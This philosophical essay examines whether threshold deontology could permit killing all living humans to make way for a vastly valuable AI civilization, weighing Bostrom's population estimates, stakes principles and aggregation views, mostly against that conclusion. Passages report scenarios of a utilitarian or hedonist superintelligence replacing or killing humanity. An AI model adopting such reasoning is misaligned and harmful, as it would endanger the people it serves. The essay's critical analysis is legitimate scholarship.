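The obvious reply is that many good concepts are vague, so vagueness about where a threshold lies does not show that there is none. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but some men are bald and others are not. Likewise, saving two lives can clearly be too little to justify torturing an innocent person, and saving a million can clearly be enough, with a wide band in between where there may be no right answer. A legislator who needs a line can draw one within the band, and its exact position will be arbitrary in the way a speed limit is.

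Alexander's deeper objection is that thresholds are alien to deontology and that deontologists add them only to escape counterexamples. Making the threshold vague doesn't answer this, because the exception would still be ad hoc. In a volume on Alexander's influence that Hurd edited, Michael Moore answers with his principle that the most stringent obligation always prevails. If he is right, nobody has to stipulate a threshold, because it is the point at which the obligation to prevent a catastrophe becomes more stringent than the obligation not to torture.

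Moore recognizes that he needs a definition of stringency that does not beg the question, because his principle is empty if an obligation counts as more stringent simply because it wins. The way we punish people provides some independent evidence of stringency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that greater wrongs deserve greater punishments, so we can rank murder above theft without first asking how many lives would justify either. But a ranking of wrongs does not tell us how many deaths it takes to outweigh one of them. Ellis worries that constraints and consequences seem incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both.

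If the lack of a common scale meant that we could never compare the wrong of torture with the deaths it would prevent, threshold deontology would fail, because a million deaths would be no closer to justifying torture than two. But people often make rough comparisons without a common scale. For example, everyone knows that one should break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to drive a dying stranger to hospital, even though nobody can say exactly how much the promise is worth. As long as some cases are clearly below the threshold and others clearly above it, arbitrariness only makes its location imprecise.

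The threshold's imprecision hardly matters in the case of AI replacing humanity. The difference between Nagel's fifty lives and a threshold of a million is trivial next to the amounts of value that successionists have in mind. If those amounts count towards the threshold at all, they could exceed any figure a threshold deontologist is likely to suggest, so the dispute is about whether they count.

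### One life short

Alexander also raises a puzzle about cases just below the threshold. Suppose that the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives and that a bomb threatens 999 people. Janik can stop it only by killing a bystander, which he may not do. But if he pulls in a stranger who is standing just outside the blast area, the bomb threatens 1,000 people and he may kill the bystander. The stranger survives unharmed along with the others, but the bystander has lost the protection of his right to life because Janik moved someone else a few yards.

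Making the threshold vague does not remove the puzzle. If 800 lives are clearly too few and 1,200 are clearly enough, Janik can start with 800 people and pull in 400 strangers to reach 1,200. He wrongs the strangers by endangering them without their consent, but only slightly if he is sure to rescue them. Most threshold deontologists would allow a slight wrong to save hundreds of lives, so the lack of consent does not remove the puzzle either. Leo Katz uses the word "avoision" for achieving by permitted steps what morality otherwise forbids.

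A better reply is to judge Janik's plan as a whole, by comparing it with what happens if he neither pulls the stranger in nor kills the bystander. In that case, 999 people die and the stranger survives. If he carries out the plan, the bystander dies, and the 999 and the stranger survive. The plan therefore saves 999 lives, not 1,000, and falls short of the threshold. The stranger's survival is not one of its benefits, because she was in no danger until Janik pulled her in.

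### Manufactured minds

The trick is easier with artificial minds. Suppose conscious programs count as much as human beings. A developer is running 999 of them on a failing server, and he can save them only by cutting the power to an innocent patient's ventilator, which would kill her. The threshold is still 1,000 lives, so he is not allowed to do it. But if he starts one more copy, which takes a few seconds, the threshold is met and he may kill her.

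Unlike Janik, the developer does not have to frighten anyone. The stranger could complain that she was safe before Janik involved her, but the new mind did not exist until the developer made it, and if its life is good, it has little reason to complain of having one. Copying could also go on for much longer. If the threshold rises in proportion to the number of victims, then killing all 8 billion humans would require 8 trillion lives on the other side. Nobody could gather that many humans, since every living human is already among the victims, but someone who could afford enough computers might be able to run 8 trillion minds, and our rights would then no longer protect us.

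If threshold deontologists could not exclude stakes manufactured like this, the objection would defeat their view, because anyone rich enough could make a constraint stop applying. They might reply that minds do not count if someone created them to make a killing permissible. That reply deals with the developer who adds the thousandth copy to reach the threshold, but not with one who fills his servers for profit and then finds that he is running enough minds to justify killing the patient. The second developer is the more realistic danger, since companies have commercial reasons to run as many copies as they can sell.

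The German judges suggest a broader rule, based on responsibility. They saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only attackers. The Bundesverfassungsgericht reasoned that the attackers had themselves created the need for force, that they could end the danger at any time by giving up, and that they had to answer for what they had set in motion. The judges were deciding whom the state may kill, not whose lives count as a reason for killing, but one can adapt the idea. Parents who have more children than they can feed acquire heavy duties towards those children. They do not acquire a right to their neighbour's kidneys. Similarly, a developer who brings minds into existence has to meet their needs at his own expense. The rule might go like this:

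*When someone asks whether he may infringe a right, S includes only losses that would have occurred even if he and his associates had not created the need to infringe it.*

The rule also covers a developer who has only committed himself to creating minds. Suppose he announces that 8 trillion minds will start running next year on land that humans now occupy, and that they will die unless the humans are gone. He can prevent those deaths by cancelling the launch, so he does not need to kill anyone. If he has deliberately made the launch irrevocable, he still created the need to kill, so the rule excludes the 8 trillion minds.

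The developer's case raises a problem that the stranger's did not. The stranger would have been alive whatever Janik did, but the thousandth mind would never have existed if the developer had not created it. Someone who thinks that creating a good life counts towards the threshold can add this life to the other 999 and reach 1,000. The rule therefore works only if S consists of losses and failing to create a mind is not a loss. If failing to create a mind is a loss, the minds the developer could create would count before he created them, so he would not need to create any to reach the threshold.

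The case is harder for a newcomer who finds 8 trillion minds already running and about to die unless humanity does. She did not create them, and they are as innocent as we are. It would be odd to tell them that their deaths do not count because of how their maker behaved. But if their deaths count fully for her, their maker can get the result he wanted by leaving the killing to somebody else. A threshold deontologist should probably extend the rule to everyone when the maker created the minds for that purpose. If he created them innocently, it is much less clear what a threshold deontologist should say about the newcomer. The theory does at least allow the claim that nobody should create minds whose survival will depend on our deaths, because doing so wrongs the people whose protection it removes, even if it doesn't wrong the minds.

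Alexander's puzzle shows that a threshold deontologist, unlike an absolutist, needs to ask where the stakes came from as well as how large they are, but it does not refute thresholds.

### Collapse into consequentialism

Consequentialists can object that threshold deontologists already agree with them, since Janik would reach the same verdicts if he held a weighted view like Amartya Sen's and counted each killing of his own as 1,000 deaths. But the verdicts sometimes differ. Suppose that Janik has posted five poisoned letters, now regrets it, and can recover them only by killing the postman. On the weighted view, killing the postman counts as 1,000 deaths and letting his five victims die counts as 5,000, so he should kill the postman. A threshold deontologist would say that he may not, because five lives are far below the threshold. Consequentialists can make the verdicts agree again by giving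 still more weight to killings that Janik commits now. But enough adjustments of this kind could probably reproduce the verdicts of almost any moral theory, so reproducing the threshold deontologist's verdicts proves very little.

The adjustments also give up the idea, important to most consequentialists, that a good state of affairs gives everyone a reason to bring it about, whoever's actions it involves. On the weighted view, Janik's reason not to kill the bystander is far stronger than anyone else's reason to stop him, as deontologists already hold. And a ranking of outcomes does not explain why the bystander in particular is entitled to complain if Janik kills him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the ability to explain this among the advantages of deontology.

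Saul Smilansky raises a different objection, which *Deontologists Can Be Moderate* (Cook 2017) quotes and tries to answer. Smilansky imagines that the only way to stop terrorists from destroying a major city is to punish an innocent person. He accepts that this might be the right decision but denies that anyone could make it as a deontologist, because punishing the innocent is a "paradigm of injustice". He thinks someone who cares about constraints below the threshold and consequences above it has a "half-and-half" position and should be called a pluralist.

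Cook replies that the halves are very unequal. If the threshold for murder is Nagel's fifty lives, the constraint outweighs consequences by about 50 to 1. He concedes that a ratio like 70 to 30 would be hard to defend as deontology. He also points out that in ordinary life a threshold deontologist follows bans on things like lying and killing, and has to think about overriding them only in emergencies.

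Cook's view of cases below the threshold is harder to accept. He holds that respecting a constraint there is not wrong in any regard, however many people die as a result. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, letting 1,001 people die would be wrong, but letting 999 die would not be wrong in any regard. Cook attributes this asymmetry to the theory's deontological core, but that only describes the asymmetry and does not defend it. It would be more plausible to say that the 999 deaths are a serious reason to act, which the constraint outweighs. Moore's account of stringency seems to support this view, but anyone who accepts it has moved closer to Smilansky's pluralism.

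If Smilansky is right, threshold deontology needs a new name, but renaming it would not change the protection it gives the 8 billion people in the test case. The collapse objection would defeat the view only if it showed that constraints have no special weight, and both Sen's weighting and Smilansky's pluralism keep that weight.

Cook's point about emergencies matters more than the dispute about names, because whether it holds depends on how the world happens to be. He thinks a threshold deontologist and an absolutist would almost always do the same thing, since very few decisions involve stakes large enough to override a constraint. That is true as long as humans and animals are the only beings whose lives are at stake. If people could create conscious minds by the trillion, and those minds counted as we do, stakes of that size might become common, and threshold deontologists would then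 agree with consequentialists much more often.

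## The argument from astronomical stakes, premise by premise

If artificial minds can raise the stakes to almost any height, a threshold deontologist may have to permit the killing of all 8 billion living humans. The argument for this goes as follows:

1. An AI civilization would contain a very large amount of value, V.
2. V is far larger than anything humanity would otherwise achieve.
3. Value of this kind counts towards the threshold for infringing a right.
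4. Every constraint has a finite threshold, including the ban on killing the innocent.
5. Killing everyone now alive is likely enough to secure V, and there is no other way to secure it.
6. So the threshold is crossed, and the killing is permissible.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because a threshold can be finite and still lie above V. The argument also requires that V exceed any threshold a deontologist would seriously propose, which its defenders can try to show by estimating how many lives the future could hold. A consequentialist needs only the claims about value and about what the killing would achieve.

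### Who holds which premise

Few authors, if any, defend the whole argument. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis probably comes closest, in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* He calls a godlike artificial intellect an "artilect" and writes that one would be "worth" a trillion, trillion, trillion human beings. He thinks the extinction of humanity would be a smaller tragedy than never building the first artilect, and he admits that this sounds monstrous. But he does not claim that anyone may kill people to avoid the greater tragedy. He describes himself as both a "Cosmist", who wants to build artilects, and a "Terran", who opposes it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists him among people who would let the smarter beings win, and adds that most AI researchers do not realize such people exist.

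Other writers hold one or two of the premises. Shiller thinks that artificial creatures could live much better than we do, but he rejects force. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), some other successionists also oppose destroying people but are open to replacement. Threshold deontologists such as Moore and Cook accept a finite threshold, though they had cases involving bombs and hostages in mind. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against the Stakes Principle, a general form of the claim that value counts towards the threshold.

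Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use that principle to argue that we ought to do what is best for the distant future. But as Wilkinson points out in *How to neglect the long term*, they limit this duty to decisions in which "there are no serious side-constraints". A ban on killing 8 billion people is as serious as a side-constraint can be, so their argument does not cover the test case.

An AI might also accept the argument. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks warns that a powerful utilitarian AI could conclude that humans take up too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would be the most efficient way to increase pleasure. That conclusion would not require any premise about thresholds. Hendrycks also imagines an AI that follows Kant, which would have to refrain from lying to us or killing us but would not necessarily care how well our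 lives went.

### Bostrom's estimates and their successors

Most of the huge numbers in this debate go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many lives we lose by being slow to settle space. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10^13 stars. With very advanced nanotechnology, a civilization could surround each star with computers that perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so the computers around one star could run 10^25 simulated people at once, and those in the whole supercluster could run 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, we lose 10^38 lives for each century of delay, or roughly 10^29 per second.

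This estimate assumes that simulated people would have experiences like ours and that simulating their surroundings would take little extra computation. Bostrom therefore repeats the calculation for biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and more than 10^13 potential lives would be lost for each second of delay.

Bostrom concludes from these figures that whether we settle space matters far more than when, although the figures seem to imply that we should develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically delay settlement by only years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A defender of replacement who accepts this has no reason to hurry. At the same rate, it would be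 worth waiting a thousand years to find out whether AI minds are conscious if this reduced the risk of a worthless future by one in a million.

Bostrom's advice that utilitarians minimize existential risk does not protect human beings as such. He defines an existential risk as one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A flourishing AI civilization would be Earth-originating intelligent life, so killing all humans to make room for it might not count as an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's later rule, Maxipok, that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The killer in the test case could claim to be following it. Bostrom writes that views combining utilitarianism with other commitments might or might not reach his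 conclusions, depending on what those commitments are.

More recent work estimates the total number of future lives instead of the cost of delay. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the expected number at about 10^30, using a model that combines several scenarios. The main estimates are as follows:

| Where the civilization lives | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
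| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| All galaxies we could affect | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Newberry assumes that a digital person would need about as much power as a human brain, around 20 watts. One per cent of the Sun's output could then support about 10^23 digital people at a time, for a total of 10^30 lives over some ten million centuries. Newberry reports that Bostrom revised his figures in 2014 to at least 10^35 biological or 10^58 digital lives. *Paper summary*, a digest of Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism, gives their figure as at least 10^24. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that the expected number is very large, although Wilkinson finds a reply by Chappell persuasive.

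Newberry's estimate is for the future of humanity, including any digital descendants, not for a civilization that replaced us. This creates a problem for the premise that V far exceeds what humanity would otherwise achieve. If people survive and create digital minds themselves, the future without the killing might also contain 10^30 lives, in which case the killing would gain nothing. The premise is more plausible if humanity would otherwise stay biological. A biological civilization that filled the Solar System would have 10^27 lives, only a thousandth of the digital number, so nearly all of V would be a gain.

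### 10^30 lives against 8 billion

Suppose V is equivalent to 10^30 good human lives and all of it depends on the killing. That is 1.25 × 10^20 lives for each of the 8 billion victims. Suppose also that the threshold for killing one innocent person is a million lives, far higher than Nagel's fifty, and that it rises in proportion to the number of victims. The threshold for killing everyone is then 8 × 10^15 lives, and V is 125 trillion times that.

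A steeper threshold makes little difference. If it rose with the square of the number of victims, justifying killing everyone would require 6.4 × 10^25 lives, and V would still be enough. If it rose with the cube, 10^30 lives would fall short, but the 10^54 digital lives in the bottom row of the table would be enough.

One could instead set the threshold for a single killing above 1.25 × 10^20 lives. But then it would be impermissible to kill the engineer to stop the automated system, because 8 billion lives is far below that threshold. In any emergency that threatened only people now alive, such a threshold would have the same result as absolutism.

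At Bostrom's rate of 10^13 biological lives per second, 800 seconds of delay loses 8 × 10^15 potential lives, or about a million for each person alive. If those lives count towards a threshold of a million per victim, it would be permissible to kill everyone alive to bring the settlement of the supercluster forward by about thirteen minutes, provided that something remained to settle it. No threshold deontologist means to permit that, and a somewhat higher threshold would not fix the problem. At a billion lives per victim, the killing would be permissible to bring settlement forward by about nine days.

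The height of the threshold therefore matters much less than whether an AI civilization would have this much value and whether value that would otherwise never exist counts.

### How much an AI civilization would be worth

Estimates based on the energy of stars measure how many minds a civilization could support, but not how many it would choose to create. Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organization that studies how common digital minds may become in the near future, expects that computing power will probably not be a hard limit on their number, and contrasts computing power with interest, comfort and felt need. The same could be true of a civilization of machines, which might devote the energy of a star to mathematics and create hardly any minds that enjoy their lives.

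Even if the minds exist, people disagree about how much their welfare should count. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this disagreement with a formula for total welfare, which in simpler notation is:

*W = ∫ e^(−rt) [H + λA] dt*

H is human welfare at each time, A is the welfare of AI systems, and λ is the weight given to A, between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, AI is a parasite, and whatever it consumes for its own ends is pure loss. If λ is 1, AI is our successor, and the collapse of human consumption is acceptable as long as A is high enough to compensate. The paper reduces the policy problem to a choice between these extremes and treats λ as something for society to settle. That is odd, because whether a mind's happiness matters does not seem to depend on what society prefers.

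A low λ does little to block the argument. 10^30 artificial lives would cross the threshold of 8 × 10^15 unless each counted for less than 8 × 10^−15 of a human life. Even if we valued a human life a trillion times as much as an equally happy machine's, they would still cross it.

The r in the formula is a discount rate, which makes welfare count for less the later it occurs. Discounting could block the argument. At one per cent a year, 10^30 lives that begin ten thousand years from now count for much less than one life today. But the same rate implies that one death today would be worse than the painful deaths of all those people. Wilkinson cites Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit among the philosophers who hold that when a person lives makes no moral difference.

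The result also depends on what makes a life good. If pleasure is the only thing of value, then filling the world with people, even very happy ones, is wasteful. Olle Häggström writes in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a superintelligent AI acting on this view would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains produce very little pleasure by that standard, so the AI would kill us. Häggström quotes a compromise from Bostrom, in which almost the whole accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, is converted into hedonium and we keep the Milky Way.

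A strict maximizer could not leave us even a much smaller preserve. According to Newberry, the Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as Earth receives. A digital civilization with 10^30 lives in the Solar System would therefore give up about 5 × 10^20 of them by leaving us the sunlight that reaches Earth, or more than 60 billion for each person now alive. If lives that never begin count towards the threshold, the lives gained by taking that sunlight would be enough to justify killing us.

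Rejecting hedonism does not necessarily lower the stakes. Bostrom argues that the loss would be enormous even if we also valued meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as such goods add up across people and do not lose value with time. A critic who rejects the premise has to question whether these goods add up this way, or deny that a new life makes the world better.

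### Hong's defence of humanity

The philosopher Frank Hong questions whether well-being should simply be added up. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) tries to give consequentialists a reason to keep humanity even if well-being is the only value and AI can have vastly more of it. He starts from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), which discusses digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources. Such minds, which Hong calls "supers", might live hundreds of subjective years in a short time, or feel pleasures that human brains cannot produce. He notes that whether AI can have well-being is an open question, and that not everyone thinks more subjective years would mean more well-being, but he sets these doubts aside to make his task harder.

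Suppose the resources needed for one happy human could support ten supers, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Hong imagines a universe whose resources support 100 humans. Someone replaces the humans one at a time, each with ten supers, until there are 1,000 supers and no humans. If each step makes the world better, the world with no humans is the best in the sequence.

According to almost every standard theory of value, each step is an improvement. Total and average well-being both rise. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, also think that ten very happy beings are better than one. The main exception is the strong person-affecting view, according to which an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody. No super is made better off, because it would not otherwise have existed. But this view has trouble with the non-identity problem, since it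 implies that the ruined climate is no worse.

Hong's solution is to give the extra weight to worse-off groups. The value of a population is *g(s) + g(h)*, where *s* and *h* are the total well-being of supers and of humans, and *g* is a function that flattens out, so extra well-being matters less the more a group already has. Suppose supers turn resources into well-being a thousand times as efficiently as humans do. If *g* is the square root, the best division gives supers about 99.9 per cent of the resources and humans 0.1 per cent. If *g* is the logarithm, each group should get about half. Even 0.1 per cent would be plenty for humans, since a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way is at least a hundred million.

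This defence is much weaker than it looks. In the square-root example, the best division has a value of about 316.4, and giving everything to the supers has a value of about 316.2, so wiping out humanity would lose only 0.05 per cent of the value. Giving everything to humans has a value of 10. If supers already existed and only one group could survive, Hong's function would therefore assign more than thirty times as much value to the supers' survival as to humanity's.

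For supers that do not exist yet, Hong adds a principle that populations containing different groups are incomparable. A world of supers is then no better than a world of humans, and nobody has a reason to create it. But it is also no worse, so a consequentialist who accepts the principle still cannot object to the outcome of the test case. Hong admits that the principle has other unpleasant results. For example, it implies that oppressing bald people to turn them into a separate group would not make the world worse.

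The theory also depends on how we divide people into groups. Hong suggests that a division matters when it explains large differences in well-being, as the division between humans and supers does, but he does not give a complete account. If every individual were a separate group, his view would become ordinary prioritarianism, which favours replacement.

Hong's argument protects humanity as a group but not the individual people in it, which is a problem from the point of view of rights. If someone killed all 8 billion of us, raised a new generation from stored embryos and gave them 0.1 per cent of the universe, the well-being of the human group would hardly change on a cosmic scale. Hong does not claim that his is the best reason to keep humanity. He also mentions Cohen, Nebel and Scheffler, who offer broadly non-consequentialist reasons not to replace valuable things with more valuable ones.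 Such reasons might protect the people who are already here, but they would need to be very strong to outweigh V, if V counts.

### The case for demoting humanity

Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that humans already give themselves too much importance. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2026), their review of three books on the moral standing of animals and machines, argues that the books stop short of the radical conclusions that their principles seem to support. It begins with a view that many utilitarians accept, that we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. If an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity, then the world's insects, which number about 10^19, would together matter as much as 10^13 humans, or more than a thousand times as much as everyone alive.

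Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use a principle that deontologists often accept, that beings who match or surpass us in conscious practical deliberation deserve at least equal rights. They add that it is not unreasonable to predict that AI systems will soon match or surpass us in this way. One might reply that humans are special because of our rationality, emotional depth or creativity. They think it suspiciously convenient to draw a line just below ourselves and then deny that there could be another above us. If our greater rationality justifies killing ants to save a person, a machine that exceeded us in rationality by as much as we exceed ants might have a similar claim to priority over us.

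The philosopher Jeff Sebo accepts what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that if ants would experience more total pleasure than humans, then other things being equal, we should bring about the ant population. The name puns on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller and much happier one. Sebo resists acting on his conclusion now for practical reasons. For instance, if humans survive, we may one day settle the galaxy and create far more happy beings than if we disappeared soon. Such reasons protect us only temporarily, and he expects that the best population in the long run will not consist mainly of beings like us.

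Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue only that if certain common principles are true, humanity deserves a radical demotion. One is tempted to accept the demotion, while the other would rather revise the principles.

Their argument makes a large V more credible, but it does much less to justify the killing. Even if AI minds deserve rights at least equal to ours, we still have our own, including the right not to be killed. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong mention, only as a possibility, that we have a duty to create superior beings and then bow out, but people can bow out without anyone killing them. Our demotion would matter more if the machines already existed and there was too little electricity to keep both them and us alive.

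## Whether rights weaken as the value at stake grows

Even if an AI civilization were worth 10^30 human lives, its value would justify killing someone only if enough value can override rights. Anyone who would allow torture to stop a hidden bomb from going off accepts that some stakes override some rights. The claim that enough value of any kind overrides them is much stronger.

### Two stakes principles

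Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill rely on a claim about stakes to defend strong longtermism. *Summary*, Thornley's digest of their paper, explains that on this view, what we do now matters mainly because of its effects on the far future. The view combines a claim about value, that in many decisions the best options are the ones with the best effects on the far future, with a claim about duty, that we ought to choose one of those options. A deontologist can accept the claim about value and deny the claim about duty, because constraints sometimes forbid the best option.

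In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill closed this gap with what Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle. According to this principle, when a great deal of value is at stake, constraints and prerogatives (permissions to favour one's own interests over the greater good) tend to become insignificant, and one then ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen grants that this is plausible at first, because we seem to decide what to do by weighing considerations against each other, and enough weight on one side tips a pair of scales.

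*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) replaced this argument with a more careful one. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Its newer premise, the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle, holds that one ought to choose a near-best option, but only when the value at stake is very high, "there are no serious side-constraints", and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor. The typical case is a philanthropist who wants to do as much good as she can and may give to any cause, where nobody has a right that she choose one charity over another.

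If the Stakes Principle is true and the AI civilization in the test case is valuable enough, the rights of 8 billion people are insignificant and someone ought to kill them. The Stakes-Sensitivity Principle does not cover the test case, because the case involves a serious side-constraint, and so even an absolutist can accept the principle. It neither forbids the killing nor supports it. Someone who wants to kill for the sake of the future could claim that a ban on killing stops being "serious" once the stakes are high enough, but he would then be relying on the Stakes Principle.

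### Jones and the World Cup

Mogensen points out that the Stakes Principle is trivially true if "high stakes" means stakes high enough to make constraints insignificant. The principle then can't help anyone decide whether actual stakes are that high. He therefore takes "high stakes" to mean only that a lot of value is at stake, and argues that the principle is false on that reading.

His example, Transmitter Room, comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. At a television station, fallen equipment has trapped a man called Jones and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left to run. Many people think we ought to free him however many viewers are watching. Mogensen's argument runs as follows:

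1. Each viewer's enjoyment of the match is good.
2. Goodness is Archimedean, meaning that enough of any lesser good is worth more than one unit of a greater good.
3. So if enough people are watching, it is better to leave Jones where he is, and better by as wide a margin as we like.
4. But we ought to free Jones, or at least we may, however many people are watching.
5. So even when a huge amount of value is at stake, it is not always true that we ought to do what is best.

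Someone who would free Jones might reject the Archimedean assumption. If no amount of enjoyment from watching football can make up for an hour of agony, then freeing him also has the better outcome, and the case is no evidence against doing what is best.

Mogensen replies with a spectrum argument. Suppose that instead of freeing Jones, we could save a much larger group of people from pain only slightly less intense than his. That would surely be better. Saving a far larger group from slightly milder pain would be better still, and we can continue in this way until we reach an enormous number of people who would be annoyed at missing the end of a match. If *better than* is transitive, so that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then sparing the viewers is better than freeing Jones.

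The same series might seem to prove that we *ought* to spare the viewers, since at each step we ought to help the larger group. Mogensen blocks this by denying that *ought to choose* is transitive. He takes a counterexample from Johann Frick, who based it on a case of Frances Kamm's. A train is heading towards five people, and there are three things we might do:

- **Turn:** divert the train onto another track, where it will kill one woman.
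- **Wait:** let the train kill the five.
- **Push:** push the woman into the train's path, which will stop it but leave her with such severe injuries that her life will be barely worth living.

If we can only turn the train or wait, we ought to turn it. If we can only wait or push the woman, we ought to wait. By transitivity, we ought to turn the train rather than push her. But turning the train kills her, while she survives being pushed, and pushing her is worse for nobody. So it is not true that we ought to turn the train rather than push her.

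The difference arises because an outcome's value seems to depend on the outcome alone, while whether an act wrongs someone can depend on what else the agent could have done. For example, pushing the woman wrongs her if we could have left her alone, but hardly wrongs her if we would otherwise have killed her.

Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, think that even *better than* is not transitive. If they are right, Mogensen has not shown that it is better to spare the viewers. But this doesn't help a defender of the Stakes Principle much, because he needs small goods to add up to large stakes. If *better than* can form a cycle, it is unclear what the total means.

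Jones's case is about a duty to help, not a constraint, since nobody infringes his rights by leaving him under equipment that fell on him by accident. One might also object to the argument on this ground, but the difference makes it stronger. If the pleasure of a billion viewers cannot defeat Jones's claim to be rescued, it can hardly defeat his right not to be electrocuted for their entertainment.

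### When there are whole lives on both sides

Mogensen does not think Transmitter Room settles the debate about longtermism, since a good future would contain much more than trivial pleasures. His main objection concerns people whose existence depends on our choices. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, thinks Mogensen concedes too much and that Transmitter Room raises a serious problem for longtermists.

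Aggregation means adding up benefits or harms that fall on different individuals. On a fully aggregative view, enough headaches always outweigh one death. On a non-aggregative view, we should help whoever has the strongest individual claim, so we should prevent the death rather than any number of headaches, or even ten severe disabilities. On a partially aggregative view, the ten disabilities outweigh the death because they are close enough to it in seriousness, but no number of headaches can.

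Heikkinen illustrates the conflict with Lisa, who has a million dollars to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person from dying or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for at least a million people over hundreds of years. Strong longtermists add up benefits over the long run, so they should favour the foundation. Someone who accepts only partial aggregation would save the dying person. Heikkinen imagines a more extreme choice between saving one person's life and preventing every broken nail in the history of the universe, where the Stakes Principle again gives the wrong answer.

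He also says the Stakes Principle looks right when someone kills one person to save thousands. Everyone involved stands to lose their life, so each person's claim is equally strong, and partial aggregation allows the claims of the thousands to add up. Partial aggregation may therefore fail to protect humanity, because the argument from astronomical stakes is about 10^30 good lives, not 10^30 headaches. If each of those minds has as strong a claim to its life as we have to ours, they vastly outnumber us.

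Heikkinen suggests a way to resist this. He finds it plausible that being brought into existence is a benefit, but a smaller one than being freed from extreme poverty. If so, the survival of humanity resembles Lisa's foundation, because it reliably provides moderate benefits to a very large number of people. A mind's claim to be created would then be weaker than a living person's claim not to be killed.

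For partial aggregation to protect us, a possible mind's claim to be created would have to be much weaker than our claims, not just weaker. Partial aggregationists let enough severe disabilities outweigh a death, and a whole happy life seems closer in importance to a severe disability than to a headache. So if a possible mind has any claim to be created, partial aggregation probably does not stop 10^30 such claims from outweighing ours. Heikkinen notes that many people would deny that creating someone benefits that person at all. That would be a much better defence for humanity, but it is unrelated to aggregation.

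Partial aggregation does protect us from machines that already exist and want slightly more than they have. Suppose that digital minds use all of the Sun's power except the share that reaches Earth, which is about one part in two billion. If they killed us and divided our sunlight equally, a mind that lives for a century could run for about a second and a half longer. Together, the minds would gain far more time than we would lose. Yet no mind has a claim to more than a second and a half, and a partial aggregationist would say that no number of such claims can outweigh a single death.

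If the machines instead used the sunlight to create new minds, each new mind would get a whole life, and the defence would fail unless possible minds have no claim to exist. Heikkinen mentions that partial aggregation also has severe problems with risk and repeated choices, and he thinks longtermists would do better to argue against it than to accommodate it. Partial aggregation is a good reason to reject the unrestricted Stakes Principle, but it leaves open whether future lives can override the rights of living people.

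### Is there a duty to do the most good?

Some philosophers reject even the modest Stakes-Sensitivity Principle, including Charlotte Unruh in her 2026 talk *Against a Duty to Make the Future Go Best*. On her view, we ought to help others often enough, but we have no general duty to do whatever helps the most, even when doing so would take little sacrifice. We may choose how we help, so a person can devote herself to a local hospital without having to prove that it does more good than research on extinction.

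Unruh draws on David Wiggins, who thought that a beneficent person helps particular people and causes rather than trying to increase the total amount of good in the world. Wiggins also thought that beneficence is limited by its nature, so it gives us no reason at all to commit an atrocity, however good the results would be. If he is right, the value of an AI civilization gives us no reason to kill humanity, and in Moore's analogy, no water collects behind the dam. But the same limit seems to leave us with no reason to kill the innocent engineer who is about to die anyway, even to save everyone else, so Wiggins's view looks more like absolutism than threshold deontology.

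Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends longtermism, replies that Unruh allows far too much latitude. In his example, a stranger is drowning and your finger is on a button that would send a robot to rescue him. It would be indecent to lift your finger without pressing the button and explain that you have chosen to devote yourself to music. If a second button would support the arts, and you could press only one, some people might let you choose the second. But if the first button would prevent a genocide, you would plainly have to press it. Chappell concludes that our latitude shrinks as the stakes grow. He adds that good people want to act well, not just do the minimum that duty requires.

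Chappell is right about the drowning stranger, and Unruh's view is hard to accept when helping requires no sacrifice. But Chappell's cases involve no constraint, because pressing the button infringes nobody's rights. They would support killing only if latitude and rights shrank in the same way. He does say that moderate constraints are also sensitive to stakes, which is what threshold deontologists believe, but that claim leaves open which stakes count.

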